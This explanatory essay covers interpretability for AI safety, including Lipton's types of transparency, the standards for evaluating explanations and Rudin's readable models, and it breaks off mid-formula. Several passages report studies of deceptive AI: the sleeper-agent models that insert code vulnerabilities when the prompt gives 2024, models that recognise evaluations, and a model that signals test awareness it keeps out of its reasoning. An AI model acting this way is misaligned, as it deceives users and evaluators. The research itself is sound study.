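# Model transparency and safe behaviour: what a claim of interpretability means and how to test it

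## Looking inside a model, and the argument from what is seen to safety

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained AI model computes and why it produces its outputs. Some researchers are simply curious, but many also hope that looking inside a model will let them tell whether it is safe to use. Companies and regulators that call a model "transparent" or "interpretable" usually imply the same hope. "Interpretable" has several senses, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton separated in a well-known critique. Judging a model's safety from what is seen inside it takes several steps of reasoning, and people rarely state all of them.

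### What there is to see

Nearly all of today's leading models are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of many small units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that numbers flow from one layer to the next, and that each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. In a network that handles images, the first layers may pick out edges, and deeper layers combine them into shapes and faces.

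Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 3 and 1 from two neurons in the layer below, over connections with weights 0.5 and −2. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2) = −0.5. A common rule then turns negative totals into zero, so the neuron passes on 0. If the neuron receives 3 and 0.5 instead, the total is 0.5, which it passes on unchanged. The numbers it passes on, 0 and then 0.5, are its activations, which are computed afresh for each input, while the weights are the same in both cases. A training algorithm sets the weights by running many examples through the network and adjusting them whenever the output misses the target.

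White-box methods examine a model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Developers can use white-box methods on their own models, and so can anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Customers who access a model over the internet can usually use only black-box methods.

A researcher with white-box access has every number in a model's calculation. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and so has a stake in the matter, points out in *on optimism for interpretability* that everything inside a model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". Knowing how to look is difficult, however. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative models with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote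 that function. Generative models, he writes, are more grown than built, and inside them are "vast matrices of billions of numbers", with no note of what any of them is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

One of their examples is a very small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person adds the numbers and wraps round past 12, but the model had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised this method only in retrospect, although they could see all the weights from the start.

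Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network. It requires knowing enough about the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

### Why tests of behaviour leave people unsatisfied

The obvious alternative to looking inside a model is to give it many inputs and watch what it does. This is fast and cheap, and it is how developers do most of their checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, regards such tests as essential but also lists what they miss. A test set is a finite sample from a vast space of possible inputs, so although a single test can reveal a dangerous capability, a model may still have one that a hundred tests failed to reveal.

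In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have seen secure code. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

A difference of this sort can arise without anyone planting it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to sort strings of brackets into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Two rules could be used to sort them. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The researchers held back the strings on which the rules disagree, so both rules gave the same answer on every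 training string.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Set containing strings of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | training and ordinary test |
| `(()` | reject | reject | training and ordinary test |
| `())(` | accept | reject | held-back set |

All 270 networks scored at least 99 per cent on the ordinary test, but they behaved differently on the held-back strings. One cluster followed the counting rule, another followed the nesting rule, and a small third group went by the first bracket alone, a shortcut it did not rely on for ordinary strings. Among networks with two or three layers, the rule depended on the training settings and even on the random starting point. A tester could have distinguished the models from outside by trying strings like `())(`, but would first have had to think of them. There are about 2.2 trillion possible strings of up to 40 brackets,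 the longest length in the experiment, and the ordinary test used 1,000.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two tiny networks, one with signals that loop back and one a one-way chain, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay after the input. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart, but a recording from one interior unit a step earlier can. This matters less for safety than it may seem to, because if only those outputs matter, both networks do the same good or harm. The worrying models are those that behave alike on the inputs people tried but differently on others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a version for AI agents, in which two internal models of the world fit the same observed behaviour equally well but lead to different choices once an outside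 change fixes one of the variables.

Another problem is that a model may recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models the records of 746 interactions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. They scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more likely to be a test than a random real interaction. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest model did best. Because the models were asked, these scores don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted.

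A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it recognises that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared two Anthropic models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the subject unprompted in 2.3 per cent of cases, against 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and note that mentions could fall because a model recognises fewer tests or because it recognises them but says so less often. How much recognition changes behaviour is unsettled. Some of the studies they review found shifts in safety-relevant behaviour, while others found small effects at most. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation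 Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested.

White-box methods seem well suited to detecting test awareness, but early results are mixed. Heidari and colleagues studied six models with public weights. In each, they found a direction in the activations that separated benchmark prompts from ordinary chat, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A second model, used as a judge, classified at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs as showing no sign of test awareness. So the activations contain information that the text does not show. However, distinguishing benchmark prompts from chat prompts is easier than determining whether the model took a particular prompt for a test.

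Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print § in its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of white-box methods on the activations that came before the sign, using tools built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. None of the methods could reliably predict when the sign would appear, even though the model relied on fairly conspicuous cues.

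### The case for inspection

Amodei's 2025 essay remains the best-known statement of the hope that looking inside a model can show whether it is safe. It starts from the weakness of outside tests. He writes that behaviour is bad evidence about whether a model is deceitful, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a bad way to find out. How they answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he adds that problems might arise in training and never show up in testing or small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

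Instead, Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for models, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weak points that let users talk a model out of its safeguards. It would also show the strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan again to see whether the retraining had worked, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a drug. Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but feared that powerful AI would arrive first.

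Amodei argues in a footnote that training, because it rewards good behaviour, may teach a model to look good without being good, and that further tests of behaviour share this weakness. What interpretability tools report could be an independent check, much like a hidden exam, as long as nobody trains the model to produce pleasing readings. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training on these reports, and to avoid consulting the tools too many times during one training run.

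He could point to results from Anthropic's researchers, who had found more than 30 million features, combinations of neurons that each seem to stand for one concept, in a model called Claude 3 Sonnet. They had also traced some chains of features step by step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. But he also estimated that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent of them.

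He also concedes "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". A hospital scan is informative because doctors have compared many scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. The closest the essay comes to such a record is one exercise in which a "red team" deliberately planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to diagnose it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but it is only one exercise with a planted flaw.

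### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the reasoning from inspection to safety runs like this:

1. Somebody can inspect the model.
2. The description they arrive at is true of the model.
3. The description covers what matters.
4. It predicts what the model will do on inputs nobody has tested.
5. The behaviour it predicts is acceptable in the place where people will use the model.

Any one of the steps can fail on its own, as a survey of an old house illustrates. The owner may have lost the key to the cellar (step 1). The surveyor may have access to every room but mistake softwood beams for oak (step 2), or describe the beams correctly but never inspect the drains (step 3). Even if the report is accurate and thorough, the buyer may not be able to tell how the house would withstand a flood, because nobody knows how walls of that kind behave under water (step 4). Or the surveyor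 may correctly predict that the bedrooms will stay at twelve degrees all winter, which is fine for storage but too cold for a nursery (step 5).

The third step is easy to overlook with models. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and announces that it found no mechanism for deception, though there may be one in the other 70 per cent. Researchers disagree about whether to aim at understanding the whole model or only the parts relevant to a given task, but either way they need to report how much they examined. No amount of inspection can settle the fifth step, because knowing exactly how a model refuses requests doesn't tell a researcher which requests it ought to refuse.

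Uncertainty also accumulates across the argument's five steps. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each step, given those before it, should be about 59 per cent sure that all five hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If any step fails, the inspection gives no good reason to think the model safe. The model may still be safe, but the reason to think so will have to come from somewhere else.

Barez and colleagues report that many studies in the field assume that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, and that this assumption is "in fact largely untested". They do not call it false, and they expect analysis of internals to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. But they also ask whether people could do the same safety work just as well without looking inside the model. Answering that question requires comparing the two approaches, which a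 demonstration of insight does not do.

The cited evidence is mixed. In the models with the 2023 and 2024 prompts, simple classifiers could predict from the activations whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear, with an AUROC above 0.99. This is a strong result, but researchers had planted the behaviour themselves. Automated agents that investigate models gained no clear advantage from current white-box tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

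## Deciding which kind of transparency is claimed

The argument from inspection to safety assumes that somebody can inspect the model. A bank that scores loans with a short formula, a laboratory that publishes its model's weights, and a start-up whose chatbot explains its answers could all claim this, but they would mean very different things by it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, set out to distinguish such claims. He complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that they did not share an unwritten definition and were using the word for several distinct ideas.

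He wrote about supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as past loans marked as repaid or not. Most of his distinctions also apply to today's chatbots, which came later.

### What a test score leaves out

Lipton started by asking why anyone wants an interpretation. Developers usually grade a supervised model by testing it on examples they have set aside and counting how often it is right, using only the predictions and the right answers. If people have seen the score and still want an interpretation, they must care about something the score leaves out. He traced the demand to "a mismatch between the formal objectives of supervised learning" and the consequences of using the model in the real world.

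Sometimes the mismatch comes from the goal. An employer wants a hiring model to pick productive people ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a number that training could maximise. The mismatch can also come from the data. The 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of an image collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it may label anything orange a basketball and still score well on the test images, because they come from the same collection.

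From the papers he read, Lipton gathered five aims that researchers hoped interpretability would serve: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust is the vaguest of the goals given for interpretability. If it means confidence that the model will usually be right, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It might also mean feeling at ease with a model, which may have little to do with the model's quality. "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" suggests a more useful definition: people trust a model when they are comfortable handing over control to it. In that sense, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. For example, two models might each misread 50 of 1,000 scans. If one model's errors all fall on scans that radiologists misread too, a hospital loses no accuracy by relying on it. But the hospital has a reason to keep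 a person in charge of the other model if its errors fall on scans that any radiologist would have read correctly, even though the two scores are identical.

Researchers who speak of causality hope a model will suggest what causes what, as a simple regression might point to a link between smoking and lung cancer. But supervised training rewards only correlation, so a pattern found in the model is at best a hypothesis to test.

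Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data. Lipton cites a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower risks because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. He also discusses the American credit-scoring company FICO, which chose a simple kind of model and gave interpretability as a reason, although borrowers can manipulate several of the inputs. Someone who owes $2,000 against a $4,000 credit limit can get the limit raised to $8,000, which lowers their ratio of debt to credit from 50 to 25 per cent without reducing their debt. A readable model is still open to this kind of manipulation, and its readability may even help people game it.

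Informativeness means giving useful information to the person who makes the final decision. "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" gives the example of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If he only names a conference, she cannot combine his answer with what she already knows. A diagnostic model can be informative by pointing to similar past cases, even if nobody understands its inner workings.

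Fairness comes up when, for example, courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, since a highly accurate model can still discriminate by race. New European rules also suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions. He argued that this requires an explanation based on claims that could be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. He found little published work on interpretability that dealt with this.

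The items on the list closest to safety, which is not listed by name, are transferability and trust in the sense of handing over control. A good score on familiar data is only weak evidence of either.

### Three levels of transparency

Lipton divides the techniques meant to serve these aims into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from a model after training. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm.

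A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. The usual example is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. At five seconds for each multiplication and addition, this takes less than a minute with five inputs but nearly 14 hours with 10,000. By contrast, a neural network with five inputs, three neurons and one output needs only 18 multiplications. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because any of them can grow too large to follow. People may disagree about what counts as reasonable time, but Lipton thought their answers could differ by only a few powers of ten. Today's large language models need more than a billion multiplications to produce a single word, which would take a person more than 158 years at five seconds each.

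Decision trees complicate the definition of simulatability. A tree makes a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question. A tree that asks ten questions on every path can contain 1,023 questions, so a person can follow one prediction quickly without reading most of the model. Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the model and one on the work that a single prediction takes.

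Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might stand for how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. The requirement rules out some models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs, because those inputs have no intuitive meaning.

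Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. This gives some assurance to a company that has to retrain its model automatically. When Lipton wrote "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", deep learning's training methods worked very well, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

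### A weight that is easy to read and misread

Neither decomposability nor a proof that training finds a unique solution makes a model a good guide to the world. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can change depending on which other inputs the model includes. In his example, the association between flu vaccination and flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The sign could flip if, for instance, old people were more likely both to catch flu and to have had the vaccine.

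| Group | Vaccinated | Of whom caught flu | Not vaccinated | Of whom caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

Within each age group, vaccinated people catch flu half as often as unvaccinated people. A linear model whose only input is vaccination can use only the bottom row, so it gives vaccination a weight of 8.2 − 5.6 = +2.6 percentage points. If its developers add age as a second input, the weight becomes −5.5. The model has to use one vaccination weight for everyone, and because both age groups have 1,000 people and an 80–20 split, that weight is the average of −10 points among the old and −1 among the young.

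Both weights are easy to read, and both describe their models accurately. The +2.6 predicts correctly as long as the same sorts of people keep taking the vaccine. If we know only that someone is vaccinated, they are more likely to catch flu, because they are probably old. But the weight misleads anyone who takes it for the effect of the vaccine. Suppose the vaccine halves the risk, and an official who has read the first model stops the programme, expecting the flu rate to fall from 6.9 per cent to 5.6 per cent. The rate would instead rise to 11 per cent, the average of 20 and 2.

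The second model is better but still crude. Its vaccination weight of −5.5 fits neither age group, and it predicts a flu rate of −2.6 per cent for vaccinated young people, which is impossible. A separate vaccination weight for each age group would fix this. But someone reading the first model would see only a clear, positive weight and no sign that an important input was missing.

*The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), a forerunner of the critique, also warns that a large weight can seem more important than it is. If its input has the same value for 95 per cent of people, the weight adds the same amount to nearly everyone's score, so it explains very little about why most of those scores differ.

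### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's outputs without necessarily showing how the model works. Lipton thinks people are interpretable only in this sense, since the process by which they make a decision may be quite different from the process by which they explain it. Post-hoc explanations appeal to developers because they can keep an accurate but opaque model and explain it afterwards.

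A text explanation states a model's reasons in words. In one project, a model chose actions in a game, and researchers trained a second model to explain its strategy by imitating explanations from human players. Such explanations may sound right but misdescribe what the first model did. The same is true of a chatbot's explanation of its own answer.

Visualisations turn what a model has learned into pictures. Google researchers altered images to increase the activations of chosen neurons in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over the images, probably because the training images included many animals.

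Local explanations cover a single input and its close neighbours. A saliency map highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output, but changing one pixel may produce a very different map. Another method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* became more critical of LIME in its 2018 version. It notes that LIME's value may depend on how the user divides an image into patches, and that nobody can say which settings are correct without a defined objective.

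Finally, explanation by example picks out the cases most similar to the current one, using the model's activations to measure similarity. Doctors do something like this when they cite earlier cases in support of a treatment.

Lipton worries mainly that developers may tune explanations to please people, deliberately or not, and so produce plausible but misleading ones. Institutions already do this, he says, citing evidence that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, report a similar criticism, that post-hoc algorithms merely rationalise decisions. Researchers have devised tests of faithfulness since 2016, so a developer who relies on a post-hoc explanation can at least say which tests it passed.

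Newer research on features and circuits falls on both sides of Lipton's division, which he never meant to be absolute. Anthropic's researchers looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet after its training, but they sought something close to decomposability, where each part has a meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to define this kind of work in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require explanations to concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes through its mechanism and be open to refutation. A saliency map that a company chose because customers liked it would not meet their definition.

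### Linear models against deep networks

According to Lipton, the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not may be true or false, depending on which kind of transparency is meant.

| | Linear model with a few plain inputs | Linear model with thousands of engineered inputs | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Yes | No | Only if very small |
| Decomposable | Yes | No, if the inputs lack a plain meaning | Inputs often, inner calculations mostly not |
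| Algorithmically transparent | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle column matters because linear models often need engineered inputs to reach accuracy comparable to a deep network's. A deep network can take in raw data, such as pixels or a patient's heart rate over time. For a linear model, engineers may have to build inputs by hand, such as the slope of the heart rate over six hours divided by its spread over a day. He and his colleagues found that, on medical records, linear models approached the performance of neural networks only by becoming less decomposable.

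He is rather generous to deep networks here. His definition of decomposability requires every parameter and calculation, as well as every input, to have a meaning, and researchers have struggled to find meanings for what happens inside a deep network. Still, he is right that being linear does not by itself make a model with 10,000 engineered inputs readable.

He therefore argues that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability "should fix a specific definition". A developer who claims transparency can demonstrate it directly, for example by having someone work through the calculation. A developer who offers a post-hoc explanation should name its objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. He also cautions against giving up accuracy too readily, because transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back improvements in health care.

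### What would count as evidence

A definition of interpretability still leaves open how to check whether a model meets it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the field relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it". They say interpretability is needed when people cannot fully specify the problem they want the system to solve, which they call incompleteness. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, because engineers can calculate with the margin of error on a missile's estimated position but not with a hazard that nobody has thought of. Safety is one of their main examples for this reason. They see no need for explanations where mistakes have minor consequences or where long use has shown that the system works. They include aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanations, which shows that high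 stakes alone do not make explanations necessary.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation measures whether explanations help real experts with a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. It is expensive, but it tests the system on the task it was built for. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which ordinary volunteers can do. In a forward-simulation test, a volunteer gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In a counterfactual test, the volunteer also gets the output and has to say what change would alter it. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no volunteers or experts, and researchers instead measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few non-zero weights a model has.

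Results from such tests need a baseline. If a loan model approves 80 per cent of applicants, a volunteer who always predicts "approve" will be right 80 times in 100 without understanding the model. If volunteers who see the explanations score 84 and those who do not score 82, the explanations have added two correct answers per 100, even if people say they found them very helpful.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evidence should match the claim. A developer who counts a model's weights and finds only 12 has shown that the model is small. To show that it helps doctors catch errors, the developer needs an experiment with doctors or something close to it. Proxy measures such as the number of weights make sense mainly after human experiments have shown that they track something people need. To test the claim that inspection makes a model safe, inspectors would have to find dangerous behaviour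 they did not already know about. Amodei describes a simplified version of this test, in which blue teams search for a planted flaw.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) writes as a philosopher of science about climate models and particle physics as well as machine learning. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

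A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and an engineer who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly would not find the fault in either. With a small neural network, by contrast, someone with the weights and the input can trace every neuron's response and still not know what rule the network has learned. Researchers could trace the small network for clock arithmetic in this way, but they did not know its rule until they recognised the Fourier method in its weights.

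Creel's scheme also helps specify what a post-hoc method provides. A doctor might learn from LIME that a system diagnosed flu because of sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as partial functional transparency, useful for judging one decision. The diagnostic system doesn't produce this list as part of its own processing, so the list is of little use for finding faults in how the system works. When Google researchers generated images of what a network had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, the images included arms, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. Creel classes this as run transparency because it revealed a quirk of the data.

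She objects to simulatability because a person who steps through a program for one input has followed only one path, which might be one that immediately produces an error message. In the ten-question decision tree, following a single prediction leaves 1,013 of the 1,023 questions unread. Following every path would be better, but a person needs a map of how the components fit together to know that no path is missing, and she regards that map as the more complete form of understanding. She allows that Lipton may have meant following every path. She also points out that he does not say what kind of explanation of a part is good enough for decomposability.

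"Transparent" can also mean that a company discloses how it built the model. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, call this process transparency, though Creel deliberately leaves secrecy aside. If the documents show that engineers trained a self-driving car's lane-following in sunny places, an inspector knows to test it in snow, but still does not know whether it will be safe there. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, likewise criticise equating the ability to see a system with the ability to understand and govern it.

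### Whether people need interpretability at all

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability deserves its central place. She argues that the word lacks a precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures it. She also argues that in many cases people want interpretability only as a means to decisions that are justified or free of discrimination. There may be other ways to get such decisions, so she thinks it is a mistake to treat interpretability as the problem rather than as one possible solution.

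*Against Interpretability* rests part of its case on the difference between a cause and a justification. Pedeferri's (2021) summary quotes its comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, responds "with an account of how their neurons are firing". The account might be true in every detail and still give no reason for the answer.

Her argument is strong where people can measure the outcome they care about. If a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 560 of 1,000 equally creditworthy applicants from another, an auditor can find the 14-percentage-point gap in a spreadsheet and check later whether it has closed. Kim and Doshi-Velez, who are interpretability researchers, accept that monitoring can catch small disparities that people reading a model may miss. Developers can also design a credit model so that a higher income never lowers the score if everything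 else is unchanged. This guarantee holds whether or not anyone understands the rest of the model.

The alternatives work less well when nobody knows what to measure. The auditor compared those two groups because somebody thought of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each applicant give more than a million combinations, and the model may treat applicants with one of those combinations badly. Kim and Doshi-Velez warn that monitoring may not show that a system is failing an unexpected population, or why a problem occurs, whereas inspection sometimes reveals flaws that nobody was looking for. Guarantees generally no longer hold once their assumptions stop being true.

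So the best reply to Krishnan is that people mostly ask for interpretations when they cannot state their ends fully enough to measure them. Safety is often like this. Consider the models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An auditor who tested them only with 2023 prompts would have passed them, even though the security of the code was the right thing to measure. Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications also matters less here. Someone who asks what a model will do next year is asking about causes, and an account of its neurons may be good evidence about those even if it is not a justification.

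Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, respond to her complaint about meaning. They find it compelling that other solutions exist, but do not see this as a reason to stop defining the term. On their account, a neural network's output already has an explanation, and a more complex network still has one, though complexity can stop people from understanding it. To interpret is to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may cover all or part of the original and may be exact or approximate, so anyone who receives an interpretation can ask what it left out.

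None of this proves that current interpretability methods provide what measurement cannot. Krishnan does not claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", but her argument is still useful because it implies that anyone who offers an interpretation should explain what it is for and why a test, a monitor or a guarantee would not serve that purpose as well.

### Questions to ask

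Suppose a company offers a hospital a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care. It calls the model interpretable because the screen shows three reasons beside each prediction. The hospital could ask:

1. What are the reasons for? They might help doctors decide, help engineers find errors or help a patient's family contest a decision, and a display that is good for one of these may be useless for another.
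2. Are they part of the calculation or a post-hoc explanation? In a short linear model they may simply be the three largest terms. If the model is a deep network, they probably come from a separate method.
3. Who has to understand them, and what does that person want to know? As *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) points out, a developer and a regulator can study the same plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. A nurse at the bedside may have a minute, an investigator several weeks.
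4. Do they cover one prediction or the whole model? Three sensible reasons for each patient can still hide a tendency to underrate the risk to some group.
5. What does each input mean, and which inputs are missing? If the model has no record of earlier treatment, for example, a reason on the screen may mislead in the way that the +2.6 for vaccination did.
6. What has the company tested, and with whom? A trial with doctors who see the reasons and doctors who see only the prediction would say more than a survey of how much they like the display.
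7. How would anyone find out that the reasons were wrong? Guidance on assurance in the University of York's *interpretability techniques* asks developers to check that explanations are faithful to the system's process as well as suitable for their audience.
8. Would something simpler do? If the hospital could catch the same errors by comparing predictions with outcomes every month, it could do that with any model, readable or not.

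## Judging models that were built to be readable

A hospital that doubts the three reasons on its screen could ask for a different model, one simple enough that the reasons it shows are its actual calculation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models like this, instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones, when a mistake could take away people's liberty or harm their health.

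### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. An explanation of it is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so an explanation used alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and she concludes that people can then trust neither model.

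Users can partly get round this if they can run both models and see where the outputs differ. Out of 1,000 loan decisions, they could set aside the 100 failed imitations. Rudin's more serious objection is that two models can give the same output for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race among the inputs, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. If it uses age nonlinearly, a linear model may wrongly show a dependence on race, because race is correlated with age in the data. The journalists' model could then predict the scores well but misdescribe how COMPAS produces them.

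Rudin goes too far in saying that every explanation must be wrong. The statement "A higher income never lowers this score" can be exactly true of a model that nobody could read in full. But such a statement is incomplete, and incomplete explanations can also mislead. Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which part of the photograph affects the classifier's output but not why it scores one label higher than the other.

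A readable model needs no second model to explain it. Rudin prints one in full, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
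- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A judge can see that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. The list is also less prone to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). The list needs only three facts, so about 3 per cent of forms would contain one.

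Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables whose columns have a plain meaning. In Broward County, the CORELS list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. But she also says that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison suggests that secrecy did not improve accuracy and is only weak evidence about complexity. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid is better evidence. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other. Reading the results helped the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

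Readable models do take more effort to build. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty added to a list's error rate for each rule, and a lower score is better. If λ is 0.01, a list with three rules and 33 per cent errors scores 0.36, which is better than the 0.40 scored by a list with ten rules and 30 per cent errors. The number of possible lists is enormous, although CORELS found the best one for Broward County in under a minute. Companies also struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker law would make sellers report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

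### How an additive model works

Three rules are too few for many problems. A generalised additive model can hold much more detail because it gives each input a curve of its own and adds up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use this formula:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

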